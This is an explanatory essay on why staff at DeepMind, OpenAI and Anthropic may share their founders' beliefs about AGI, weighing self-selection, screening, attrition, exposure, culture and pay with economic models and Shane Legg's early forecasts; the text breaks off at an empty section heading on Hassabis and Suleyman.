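# Founding beliefs of frontier AI labs and the self-selection of staff who share them

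## The labs, the beliefs and the ways staff could come to share them

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The founders of three such labs, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic, held strong views about artificial general intelligence (AGI) before starting them, and many of their early employees came from communities that already shared those views. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though each lab words it differently. Some of what lab staff believe about AGI may come from being close to the evidence, as outsiders often assume. But if a lab mostly attracts people who already agreed with it, their agreement is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. So it matters how much of the agreement existed before they joined and how much came from the work, the workplace or the pay.

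### The three labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $650 million. It is now a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and had about 6,000 employees in 2025. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

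OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose founders included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk. It added a for-profit arm in 2019. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit foundation has controlled a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to pursue a stated mission alongside profit. At that time the foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the other 47%. OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public. Brockman, its president, thinks it will be ready to do so in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*.

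Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five others founded Anthropic in 2021. It too is a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Outside shareholders have little say because the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

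### Four beliefs that people run together

"They all believe in AGI" can mean at least four things.

1. AGI is feasible and near. This is a claim about timelines, a timeline being a person's estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive.
2. Scaling is the way there. The scaling hypothesis holds that more computation, more data and larger models will by themselves yield much more capable AI.
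3. AGI could be catastrophic. The usual worry is existential risk: human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
4. A careful lab should therefore build it.

Hassabis wrote in August 2026 that he feels AGI "is close at hand". A person can believe this without any view about the method or the danger. Effective accelerationists, for example, want AI to progress with as few restrictions as possible and deride people who fear disaster as "doomers".

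The scaling hypothesis is about how much AI models improve when they are given more computing power and data. An engineer can accept it and still expect AGI to be decades away because they think chips, electricity or data will run short first. A lab's spending is probably the best public evidence of how firmly it holds the hypothesis. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, at about $895.4 billion, against revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that capacity will serve paying customers, so the figure overstates how much the company is betting on scaling alone.

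Fear of AI catastrophe predates any evidence from large language models. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began warning in the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, years before OpenAI produced its first GPT model in 2018. Someone could believe AGI is a hundred years away and will need a method nobody has thought of yet, and still expect it to end badly.

The careful-lab belief needs the most premises. The danger of AGI alone seems like a reason not to build it. To justify starting a lab, one must also believe that somebody will build AGI regardless, that a careful company at the front can change how things go, and that this company will stay careful under pressure from rivals and investors. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks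 spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. No one can guarantee the last premise in advance, but on the day of the listing Dario Amodei promised to bend to neither business nor political pressure, in a message reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, accepted that AGI is dangerous but not that a careful lab should therefore build it. He quit in September 2026 with a public warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to an AFP explainer in The Standard. Conversely, someone who gives little weight to catastrophe may still want a careful lab to build AGI for its benefits, and Amodei's own message draws on his father's death from a disease that later became curable.

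Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, investigated similar beliefs. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that the research team he joined there in 2019 and later led used the slogan "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" for the hypotheses it was investigating. "Soon" and "bad" match two of the beliefs above. The four hypotheses don't settle whether a worried person should work at a company that builds AI. Carlsmith addresses that question separately, while explaining why he was about to join one himself.

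Anyone who takes a job at a frontier lab has more or less accepted the careful-lab belief, or at least does not mind acting as if it were true. Staff can therefore be expected to agree almost unanimously on that belief, but this does not show that they agree as much about timelines or extinction.

### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good. The Standard traces its roots to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer reasoned that if it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child, it is right to make larger sacrifices for children far away, because distance should not matter. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill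 and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. The movement has been called effective altruism since 2011, according to Quartz's *Effective altruism is trying to save mankind from extinction*.

AI entered the movement through its method for choosing causes. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) explains that effective altruists favour causes that are large, tractable and neglected. Preventing extinction ranks very high on size. Cutting the chance of an event that would kall all eight billion people now alive by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives on average. Longtermism, the branch of the movement that gives great moral weight to future generations, also counts everyone who might live later, which makes the number vastly larger. AI risk was also neglected, since for years hardly anyone worked on it. The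 case is weakest on tractability, because nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the odds of extinction, so any estimate depends heavily on a guess. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports the movement, told AFP that global catastrophic risk is the most controversial of its three big causes, the other two being global poverty and factory farming.

By contrast, the concern with AI came before the rationalist community, the online and Bay Area network that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Its members try to reason better by thinking in probabilities and watching for their own biases. Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to work on advanced AI, and started LessWrong only in 2009, so people who came for the essays on clear thinking also found the argument about AI there. According to Transformer's *The perils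 of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to enter the field.

The two movements now overlap heavily in members, ideas and funding. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, by Transformer's count. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main backer, which makes the outlet's criticism of the funder's circle more credible. EA donors also helped finance Anthropic's start.

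A count of self-described effective altruists at a lab would very likely be too low, because people's labels for themselves are a poor guide to who belongs to the movement. Amodei says he is not part of EA. Saying so has also become prudent, since by September 2026 a White House memo was attacking the movement as catastrophist and sectarian, Yáñez-Richards reports.

### Six explanations for agreement

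A survey might find that nearly everyone at a lab expects AGI soon. Self-selection, screening and selective attrition could produce that result without anybody changing their mind. Exposure, socialisation and financial incentives work mainly by changing minds. Several of these six processes can operate at once.

Self-selection means that people choose where to apply according to views they already hold. The case for it rests largely on what early applicants gave up. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded AI alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values, as "very fringe". Few people enter a fringe field without first finding its arguments convincing. If self-selection is the main reason staff share a lab's beliefs, there should be dated records of staff expressing those beliefs before they applied,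 and rejected applicants should hold similar views. Early cohorts should also be more uniform in their views than recent ones, because the field has become fashionable. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with research mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

Employers also choose, and picking among applicants by their views or values is called screening. A company whose founders describe it as "deeply values-driven" has an obvious reason to screen. Screening can also happen without any policy, through referrals. Alex Altair, who vetted applicants for a small independent research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than a stranger from the internet. His team is not a frontier lab, but large firms use personal networks too. If applicants who share a lab's beliefs get offers more often than equally skilled applicants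 who doubt them, the lab is screening, because self-selection alone would not produce that difference.

A lab could also hire people with mixed views and become uniform later through selective attrition, in which people leave at different rates according to their views. Prominent researchers can change labs easily, so staying for years is also a choice. ETV Bharat reports that in June 2026 Noam Shazeer went from Google to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic, though its account does not link either move to beliefs about AGI. Selective attrition would make agreement rise with length of service even if no individual's opinion changed, and detecting it requires a record of what the leavers thought when they joined. Coxon, however, left out of greater alarm, so attrition can remove the most frightened people as well as the sceptics. The staff who remain would then agree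 above all that the lab should exist.

Staff may share these beliefs because of exposure, meaning that hands-on work with AI systems changed their minds. This is the explanation most flattering to them, and they do see things that outsiders cannot. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors, and the best language models are closed to everyone except their developers. If exposure explains the agreement, sceptics who join should change their minds after particular results, and so should outsiders with the same access. Staff with different levels of access could also be compared within a single company, since some lab employees report having little more access than academics do. However, exposure can explain only some of the shared beliefs, because experiments bear on scaling and perhaps on timelines, but hardly at all on whether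 a careful lab should build AGI.

Socialisation is a change of belief that comes from colleagues, leaders and workplace culture. Transformer portrays a Bay Area safety scene in which almost everyone has close friends, co-workers or partners at a lab or in the same office, and some researchers live with and date only one another. Dissent there can be socially and professionally risky. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the inner workings of neural networks, to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". A former OpenAI employee said that policy, legal and communications staff there combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. This screening changes what people publish before it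 changes what they think, but colleagues learn from what others are willing to say. Most of this evidence concerns safety researchers, a minority of lab staff. If socialisation is at work, newcomers should drift towards their own team's opinions, even on questions where the team's work offers no evidence, and drift back after they leave.

Money may also lead staff to share these beliefs. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50. Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings that day, according to both The Tech Portal and Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. A person with most of their wealth in such shares has a strong motive to believe that AGI is near, that scaling works and that the company is a force for good. Money explains fear of catastrophe less well. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity",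 as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, which is an unusual way to promote a stock. However, securities law obliges companies to disclose risks, and Transformer argues that labs use such warnings to present themselves as the responsible builders. If money shapes belief, staff with larger stakes should hold these beliefs more strongly, and their beliefs should soften once they have sold. It will be possible to check this by May 2027, because most of the remaining shares can be sold within 180 days of the listing. Money explains the beliefs of late joiners better than those of founders, who had at most the hope of a fortune when they started.

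### Why the order of events matters

If ten people independently judge a claim, each with a 60% chance of being right, and all ten think it true, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58. If a company instead hires ten people *because* they think the claim true, their agreement leaves the odds unchanged. As long as enough believers apply, the company will fill its ten posts whether the claim is true or false. The informative number is the share of believers in the whole pool, including people who never applied.

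Real hiring is less strict than that, and shared influences weaken the evidence from staff agreement in the same way, but less severely. If *n* people's estimates of a timeline have an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as precise as the mean of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimates. For a thousand employees and a correlation of just 0.1, that comes to about ten. Beliefs formed through exposure have the same problem, because the agreement of a thousand people who watched one model pass one test rests on a single test. If the test was very good, its result deserves weight, but the number of people who saw it adds little.

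Self-selection does not make the beliefs false. Yudkowsky's early readers may have been right about AI for reasons unrelated to who later employed them, and a sceptic still has to answer their arguments. But if staff held the beliefs before they joined, an outsider should weigh the original arguments and add very little for the number of staff who agree. If a lab hired doubters who changed their minds after seeing results, that change is evidence about the results. Such cases are hard to document, because few people write down what they think about AGI before taking a job, and those who do are disproportionately people who were already arguing about it online.

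## Why firms end up staffed by people who agree

Colleagues tend to agree with one another in most industries, so an account of agreement inside AI labs can start with research on ordinary firms. The central theory is from *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* by Van den Steen, an economist at the MIT Sloan School of Management (2005; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2010). He gave two reasons why members of an organisation end up with similar beliefs: people prefer to work with others who share their beliefs, and people who work together learn from the same events. The first reason covers both self-selection and screening, because employees and employers each act on that preference. The second is close to exposure.

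### Sorting, then learning together

Economists usually assume that everyone starts with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence, and that people disagree only because they have seen different things. The theory instead lets people start with different priors and know that they do. Van den Steen (2001), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, had already defended this idea. Bayes' rule determines how a rational person revises a prior given new evidence, but not what the prior should be, so two equally intelligent people with identical information can still assign different probabilities. People in these models don't change their minds merely because they meet someone who disagrees.

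The assumption that people still disagree after comparing notes seems reasonable for AGI timelines, since people who have read the same papers have disagreed about them for years. One can object that a well-informed opponent's opinion is itself evidence, so sensible people should move towards each other. If they did, there would be less disagreement for firms to sort through hiring.

The logic of sorting fits into a few lines, in a version simpler than the published one. A firm must choose between two courses of action, A and B, and exactly one of them will work. Success is worth *s* and failure is worth nothing. The manager believes with probability *m* that A is right, where *m* is above ½, and she is hiring an employee who will make the choice. If the employee also favours A, she expects the firm to earn *sm*. If he favours B, she expects *s*(1 − *m*). Agreement is therefore worth

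*s*(2*m* − 1)

to her. With a million dollars at stake and *m* at 0.9, she would give up as much as $800,000 to get the employee who agrees. At 0.6 she would give up only $200,000, and a manager with no opinion would pay nothing. The employee does a similar sum from the other side. If his pay depends on the firm's success, he would rather work where he expects the decisions to be right, which means under a boss who shares his view.

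A lab manager who is sure that scaling works may like and respect a sceptic but still not want them in charge of the computing budget.

People who work together watch the same projects succeed and fail. Suppose two colleagues put the chance that A is right at 30% and 70%, and then see a result that both consider ten times as likely if A is right. Their estimates rise to 81% and 96%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 15. Staff at another firm, watching other projects, may be converging on B.

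Agreement is more valuable when more is at stake, so Van den Steen expects more of it among important employees and in firms whose employees make important decisions. Agreement is also worth more to managers with strong beliefs, so they should be the choosiest. Van den Steen also expects agreement to be strongest in older firms, which have had longer to learn together, and in successful ones, because success tends to strengthen everyone's belief in the course the firm took. Early hires matter most because the firm's later path depends on them, so managers should be especially selective at the start. Frontier labs have most of these features, though they are not very old.

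A firm could also keep its beliefs after replacing its whole staff. When someone leaves, the remaining colleagues choose a successor based on their own beliefs, and the successor then learns from the same events as they do.

An outsider has reason to think that firms overvalue agreement. Agreement has real benefits, since a manager has less need to watch employees who would make the same choices as she would. But she values it according to her own confidence. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and an outsider gives A a 60% chance of being right. One manager gives A 80% and another gives it 40%, so their average belief matches the outsider's. For each dollar at stake, the first manager would pay 60 cents for an employee who agrees with her, and the second would pay 20 cents. To the outsider, agreement is worth 20 cents in the first firm and minus 20 cents in the second, where a dissenter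 would do better, so both firms overpay.

Earlier economic theories treated culture as something firms create for its own sake. Van den Steen showed that it can be a side effect of other purposeful actions, and that firms can therefore have too much of it. So near-unanimous agreement at a lab would not by itself show that anyone set out to produce it.

### Managers with strong convictions

Until 1995 Microsoft and Sun Microsystems held nearly opposite beliefs about the future of computing and pursued very different strategies. Van den Steen used the two firms to introduce his earlier paper on vision, his term for a manager's very strong belief about the right course for the firm.

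In this model an employee chooses whether to work on a project of type A or type B and how much effort to put in. More effort makes him more likely to come up with a project. The manager approves the project if its expected return to the firm covers the cost of carrying it out, which varies at random. If the project succeeds, the two of them bargain over the proceeds. The employee therefore cares about both whether the manager will approve the project and whether it will work. If *m* is the manager's probability that A is right and *w* is the employee's, the expected reward for proposing A is proportional to *mw*, and the reward for proposing B is proportional to (1 − *m*)(1 − *w*). He proposes A whenever *m* + *w* is greater than 1, so when the two disagree, the choice of project follows the belief of whoever has the stronger conviction.

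The paper gives the example of a software product manager who thinks the internet is a fad but works for a chief executive who firmly believes in it. If the chief executive gives the internet a 90% chance and the manager gives it 30%, the manager will still build internet features, because 0.9 × 0.3 is much larger than 0.1 × 0.7. He would work on the older features only if his own estimate fell below 10%, and even then he would have little hope of approval. Anyone judging the company by its products would conclude that both of them believed in the internet. Similarly, a researcher's choice of project at a lab reflects the boss's beliefs as well as the researcher's.

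As a manager's convictions grow stronger, employees who go along with them work harder and enjoy their jobs more because approval becomes more likely, while employees who go against them become discouraged. People with no firm opinion also prefer a manager with strong convictions, whatever those convictions are.

These effects sort people between firms. Suppose two firms compete for staff, with managers who give A probabilities of *m*₁ and *m*₂, *m*₁ being the higher. Every employee whose own probability exceeds

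(1 − *m*₂) / (*m*₁ + 1 − *m*₂)

joins the first manager, and everyone below that figure joins the second. With managers at 0.9 and 0.3, the dividing line is 0.44. An employee at 0.45 thinks that B is slightly more likely to be right, and yet he joins the firm that is committed to A, because its manager is more decisive. The model therefore leaves room for mild sceptics inside a firm with a strong creed. It has only two options and lets firms grow without limit, and Van den Steen says that such results largely disappear once firms are limited in size.

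Investors may even want an overconfident manager. Once the people who disagree most strongly have gone to work elsewhere, a little extra conviction in the manager makes the remaining staff work harder and leads the firm to take on only a few marginally bad projects. Under fairly weak conditions, a board should therefore appoint someone with stronger beliefs than its own.

Hindsight also makes conviction look better. Van den Steen imagined many firms, some led by managers whose confidence matches the true odds and others by overconfident managers. The overconfident managers approve more projects, and they earn the most if they are right and lose the most if they are wrong. With enough firms and employees, both the best and the worst performers will almost certainly have overconfident managers. He suggested that Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and other famous founders may have believed more strongly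 than the odds justified and happened to be right. The effect is larger in more uncertain markets, and the AI market is very uncertain. The enormous growth of OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that its founders had good grounds for their confidence at the start, since founders who were equally confident about something else may have gone out of business.

A footnote in the same paper suggests that employees' beliefs can affect the pay they accept, as well as the other way around. Employees of a company with a visionary manager will often believe in its business model more strongly than its owners do, so stock options amount to a bet between the staff and the owners. People who believe in the company should be most willing to take their pay in options. If the employees with the most shares in a lab also turned out to be the firmest believers in AGI, owning the shares might have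 shaped their beliefs, or their beliefs might have led them to accept the shares.

### Founders who choose one another

Founders usually pick their partners before there is a firm to apply to. In *Can Cognitive Biases Explain Venture Team Homophily?*, Parker (2009) sought to explain why most new ventures have founders who resemble each other, a tendency sociologists call homophily, even though dissimilar teams tend to perform better. One explanation is that founders can pick only from the people they know, and people mostly know others like themselves. Parker asked whether founders would choose similar partners even if they could choose anybody.

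His model has two founders who put in efforts *x* and *y*. Revenue is θ*n*(*xy*)ᵃ, where *n* is the number of potential customers, θ is the unknown fraction who will buy, and *a* is a number between 0 and ½. Costs are *x* + *y*. A founder who expects θ to be *E* chooses his own effort and also works out the effort he would like from a partner, written as *y* = λ*x*. He therefore wants the largest possible value of

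*En*λᵃ*x*²ᵃ − (1 + λ)*x*.

Setting the slope to zero for λ gives *aEn*λᵃ*x*²ᵃ⁻¹ = λ, and doing the same for *x* gives 2*aEn*λᵃ*x*²ᵃ⁻¹ = 1 + λ. Together they imply 2λ = 1 + λ, so λ = 1, which means he wants a partner who works exactly as hard as he does.

More optimistic founders work harder in this model because they expect more customers, so a partner who makes the same effort must share the founder's beliefs. In the founder's opinion, a less optimistic partner would do too little, and a more optimistic one would run up costs that demand would never cover. This result depends partly on the assumption that both founders contribute in the same way, so it would fit two researchers better than a researcher and a fundraiser.

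If Parker is right, introducing founders to more people will not make their teams more varied, because a wider choice makes it easier to find a like-minded partner. An online community organised around an unusual belief, as LessWrong partly was, would be close to ideal for finding one.

Parker also adds self-serving bias to the model, the habit of crediting good results to oneself and blaming bad ones on luck. His biased founder revises his beliefs after sales that match or beat his expectations and ignores the rest. Suppose he expects half of his potential customers to buy, and sales alternate between 30% and 60%. The true average is 45%, but he counts only the good months, so his estimate climbs towards 60%. Two founders who began with the same optimism and share this habit would both become more confident. A lab's staff could likewise sincerely report that experience had convinced them,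 when they had in effect ignored half of it.

The data on founding teams fit the model but are a weak test of it. In a large American panel of new ventures, only one in eight changed its team over four annual surveys. In another American survey, 68% of business owners thought their odds of success were better than those of others in their sector, and 5% thought them worse. However, most of the evidence on similarity concerns gender, ethnicity and occupation. There is much less on whether founders share beliefs, which is what matters for AI labs.

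### How long a founding culture lasts

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider reached a similar conclusion in 1987 without a formal model. His attraction-selection-attrition account holds that a firm attracts people who like what it stands for, selects those who seem to fit, and loses those who turn out not to. These steps correspond to self-selection, screening and selective attrition. The account doesn't require anyone to calculate the value of agreement, since people may simply go where they feel at home.

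In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues tested this kind of selection across 6,917 American-listed companies from 2002 to 2021. They scored the companies on innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, based on the language executives used when answering questions on earnings calls, the regular meetings at which companies discuss results with investors. They added the five scores to get one measure of how strong a company's culture was, covering 55,377 company-years.

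The differences between companies lasted. When Li and colleagues sorted companies into four groups by score, the gap between the top and bottom groups was 14.2 points. Ten years later it was 8.1 points, or 57% of the original, with most of the narrowing in the first few years. Lasting differences between firms accounted for 86% of the variation that their statistical model explained, and differences between chief executives for 13%. The figures were 95% and 1% in a smaller sample of firms that had employed a chief executive who also ran another company. Such firms make it easier to tell the chief executive's influence from the firm's.

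A score one standard deviation higher at a company's stock-market listing also predicted later scores 0.45 standard deviations higher, a stronger link than for any other characteristic examined. The link held after excluding years when a founder was still chief executive or a director, although in that sample it faded somewhat over time. The median company was nine years old when it listed, so the listing score is an imperfect record of what the founders created. A separate measure, based on employees' Glassdoor reviews, showed no significant change in culture around the listings of 374 firms. If Anthropic resembles these firms, going public will not quickly change its culture.

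Li and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. They inferred chief executives' ancestry from their surnames, and their comfort with uncertainty from their ancestry. Firms tended to appoint executives whose inferred attitudes matched the existing culture. When a chief executive died, fell ill or retired, the successor was more likely to be gone within three years if their inferred attitude differed more from the predecessor's. Among 1.8 million immigrant employees, those from countries whose prevailing values were further from their employer's were more likely to leave. Surnames and countries are crude guides to what an individual values, and the researchers call this evidence suggestive.

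Firms also seem to change people. In 320 cases where an executive left one company to become chief executive of another, a stronger culture at the old company was associated with better product quality at the new one. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the old company had a lasting influence on the executive. They do not show whether choosing people or changing them matters more.

Culture may persist less at an AI lab than at the firms in these data. Li and colleagues cite research on national cultures which found that traditions weakened faster where the climate varied more between generations. They infer that major technological disruption could weaken firms' traditions in the same way, and AI companies have been through a lot of it.

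### Two labs with the same headcount of believers

Invented numbers can illustrate the trouble with counting believers. Suppose there are 100,000 eligible researchers, and 10% of them believe that AGI is near. Half of the believers and a tenth of the others apply to a lab. The lab makes offers to 20% of the believers who apply and 10% of the other applicants, and all of them accept. It has hired 1,000 believers and 900 others, so 53% of its new staff are believers.

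Believers then leave at 10% a year and the others at 20%. After three years 729 believers and 461 others remain, so 61% are believers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

A second lab hires 1,900 people from the same pool by lottery. It gets 190 who believe AGI is near and 1,710 who doubt it. Over three years, 57% of the doubters change their minds because of the lab's work. For simplicity, we assume nobody leaves.

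| | Lab that selects | Lab that hires at random |
|---|---|---|
| Believers when hired | 1,000 | 190 |
| Others when hired | 900 | 1,710 |
| Share of believers when hired | 53% | 10% |
| Staff who changed their minds | 0 | 975 |
| Believers after three years | 729 | 1,165 |
| Others after three years | 461 | 735 |
| Share of believers after three years | 61% | 61% |

An outsider who surveyed both labs in the third year would get the same answer from each. But at the random-hiring lab, 975 people who had no special reason to agree changed their minds because of the results, while no one at the selecting lab did.

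Selection can have this large an effect because each stage multiplies the odds that a person is a believer. Those odds start at 1 to 9 in the pool. If believers apply five times as often as others, the odds are multiplied by 5, and if they pass interviews twice as often, the odds double. If 90% of believers and 80% of others stay each year, three years of departures multiply the odds by (0.9/0.8)³, or about 1.42. The final odds are roughly 1.58 to 1, so believers make up about 61% of staff. A lab could reach this figure without deliberately testing for belief.

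Comparing new staff with old does not tell the two labs apart, because agreement rises with length of service in both. A record of what staff believed before they were hired would show the difference, since agreement started at 53% in one lab and 10% in the other. Ideally the record should predate the application, because applicants have a reason to sound convinced in interviews.

Even that record doesn't explain why the share of believers at the selecting lab later rose from 53% to 61%. Doubters may have left, or everybody may have stayed and 18% of the doubters changed their minds. The leavers' records would show which happened.

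### What the models leave out

This research covers ordinary business decisions and company values, and none of it tests AI labs. The evidence Van den Steen cites for sorting comes from sociological studies of how firms and employees judge fit, and it relates more to values than to beliefs. He expects the same to hold for beliefs, especially among executives. The scores in *Set in Stone* also relate more to values, and a company could keep valuing teamwork for decades while its beliefs about scaling changed completely.

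The theory should apply more strongly to some shared beliefs among lab staff than to others. In Van den Steen's account, people seek partners who agree with them because agreement affects decisions. Belief in scaling fits this well, since it determines what a lab builds and how it spends its money. Beliefs about timelines fit too, because they affect how long a lab can wait for a return. The belief that AGI could cause human extinction affects profits less directly, and a lab might tolerate a lot of disagreement about it among people who would all train the same model. The pressure to agree should be stronger at a lab whose leaders would delay or cancel a release out of fear of catastrophe, because the belief would affect decisions there.

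Skill can also outweigh agreement. The manager who would give up $800,000 to get an employee who agrees with her should still hire the sceptic if he is worth $1 million more. The model predicts the most agreement among senior staff, but labs compete for a small number of outstanding researchers and may screen them less strictly than it suggests.

Finally, these models do not explain where a belief in AGI comes from. Van den Steen takes the manager's prior as given, and Parker chooses not to examine why his founders are optimistic. Li and colleagues do look at founders' backgrounds, and find that founders who grew up in racially diverse counties tended to create stronger cultures and that those who began their careers in a recession tended to create weaker ones. Neither finding would help predict which founders would become convinced that machines would soon match human intelligence.

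## What DeepMind's founders believed before there was a lab

When Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, he had been predicting for a decade that human-level AI would arrive around 2025. He had also written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and given a public talk on how they could go disastrously wrong. He left the fullest written record of the three founders. DeepMind's later success could not have influenced what he wrote before the company existed, but it is largely why people still read those writings.

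### Legg's thesis

Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, his thesis at the University of Lugano, studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it needs infinite computing power. Legg used the theory to define a measure of intelligence. The score of an agent π is

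Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

summed over every computable environment μ. V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore counts about a thousandth as much. Agents score well by earning rewards in many different environments, so a program that can only play chess scores almost nothing.

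In the last chapter Legg asked whether anyone could build a superintelligent machine and whether it would be a good idea. He argued only that nobody could rule out building one. He noted that the brain runs on about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could draw 10 megawatts, and that wires on a microchip carry signals about 4 million times as fast as nerve fibres do. He estimated that the brain does roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, since the cortex has about 10¹⁴ synapses and neurons fire on the order of 100 times a second. The fastest computer in 2008 managed about 10¹⁵. If the brain needed a hundred times more than his estimate, he thought a big enough machine would be about ten years away.

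Legg got his account of the danger from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Legg thought that even a small chance of this justified preparing early, because societies take a very long time to settle moral questions. He called Yudkowsky's organisation, then known as the Singularity Institute, perhaps the leading organisation working on the problem.

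Legg said most researchers treated the subject as almost taboo, so he probably had little to gain in academia by raising it. He found support elsewhere, winning a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

### Legg's forecasts

By December 2009 Legg was working at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. In his yearly review of his predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. He was 90% confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

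He later described this forecast as a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates. For a log-normal, the mean divided by the most likely value equals exp(1.5σ²), where σ measures the spread. Counting from the start of 2010, the most likely wait was 15 years and the mean wait was 18, so σ² is about 0.12. The median wait is then 15 × exp(0.12), or about 17 years, so the forecast implies even odds by about 2027.

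Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, commented that such a narrow range needed an explanation for why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about AGI and thought about the growth of computing power. Those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, but he conceded that this was "quite likely a selection bias", both in whom he asked and in who bothered to study all of those subjects. Legg answered "Let's hope that he's right" when Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as an expert who disagreed strongly.

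Legg had explained his worry a few weeks earlier, in a talk to about 50 people in London on Halloween. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that Legg expected very powerful desktop computers, good algorithms for deep neural networks, and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from rewards by the early 2020s. Many research groups would then be building brain-like AGI, and the most promising would get to run their programs on supercomputers a thousand times more powerful. Superintelligence might appear quite suddenly. He did not expect anyone by then to have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that stays safe however intelligent it becomes.

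In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg answered a questionnaire about AI risk that a member of LessWrong was emailing to experts. He gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or disaster got in the way. He said the chance of badly made AI causing human extinction within something like a year of human-level AI might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

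These numbers are less precise than they look. In December 2011 Legg said he was leaving his log-normal forecast unchanged, and that forecast implies less than a 1% chance of AGI arriving after 2050. In the questionnaire he had put that chance at 10%.

| Legg's forecast | Made in | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer reaches about 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 | 2009 | Happened in 2022 |
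| No practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s | 2009 | Correct |
| An early "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019, with learned vision, hearing, movement and language | 2011 | DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, without hearing |
| Human-level AGI most likely in 2025 | 2009 | Legg did not claim this had happened by December 2025 |
| Even odds of human-level AGI by 2028 | 2011 | Still open |

Legg has barely changed his date since. In December 2025 he said that "minimal AGI" was one to five years away and probably about two, according to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*. If his 2009 curve is updated only on the fact that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the date for even odds moves to about the end of 2030. Legg's estimate was about three years earlier, so progress had exceeded his expectations, he had lowered the bar, or both. He now defines minimal AGI as a system that no longer fails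 at cognitive tasks in ways that would surprise us in a person, and he reserves "full AGI" for the whole range of human thought, including genius.

### Hassabis and Suleyman

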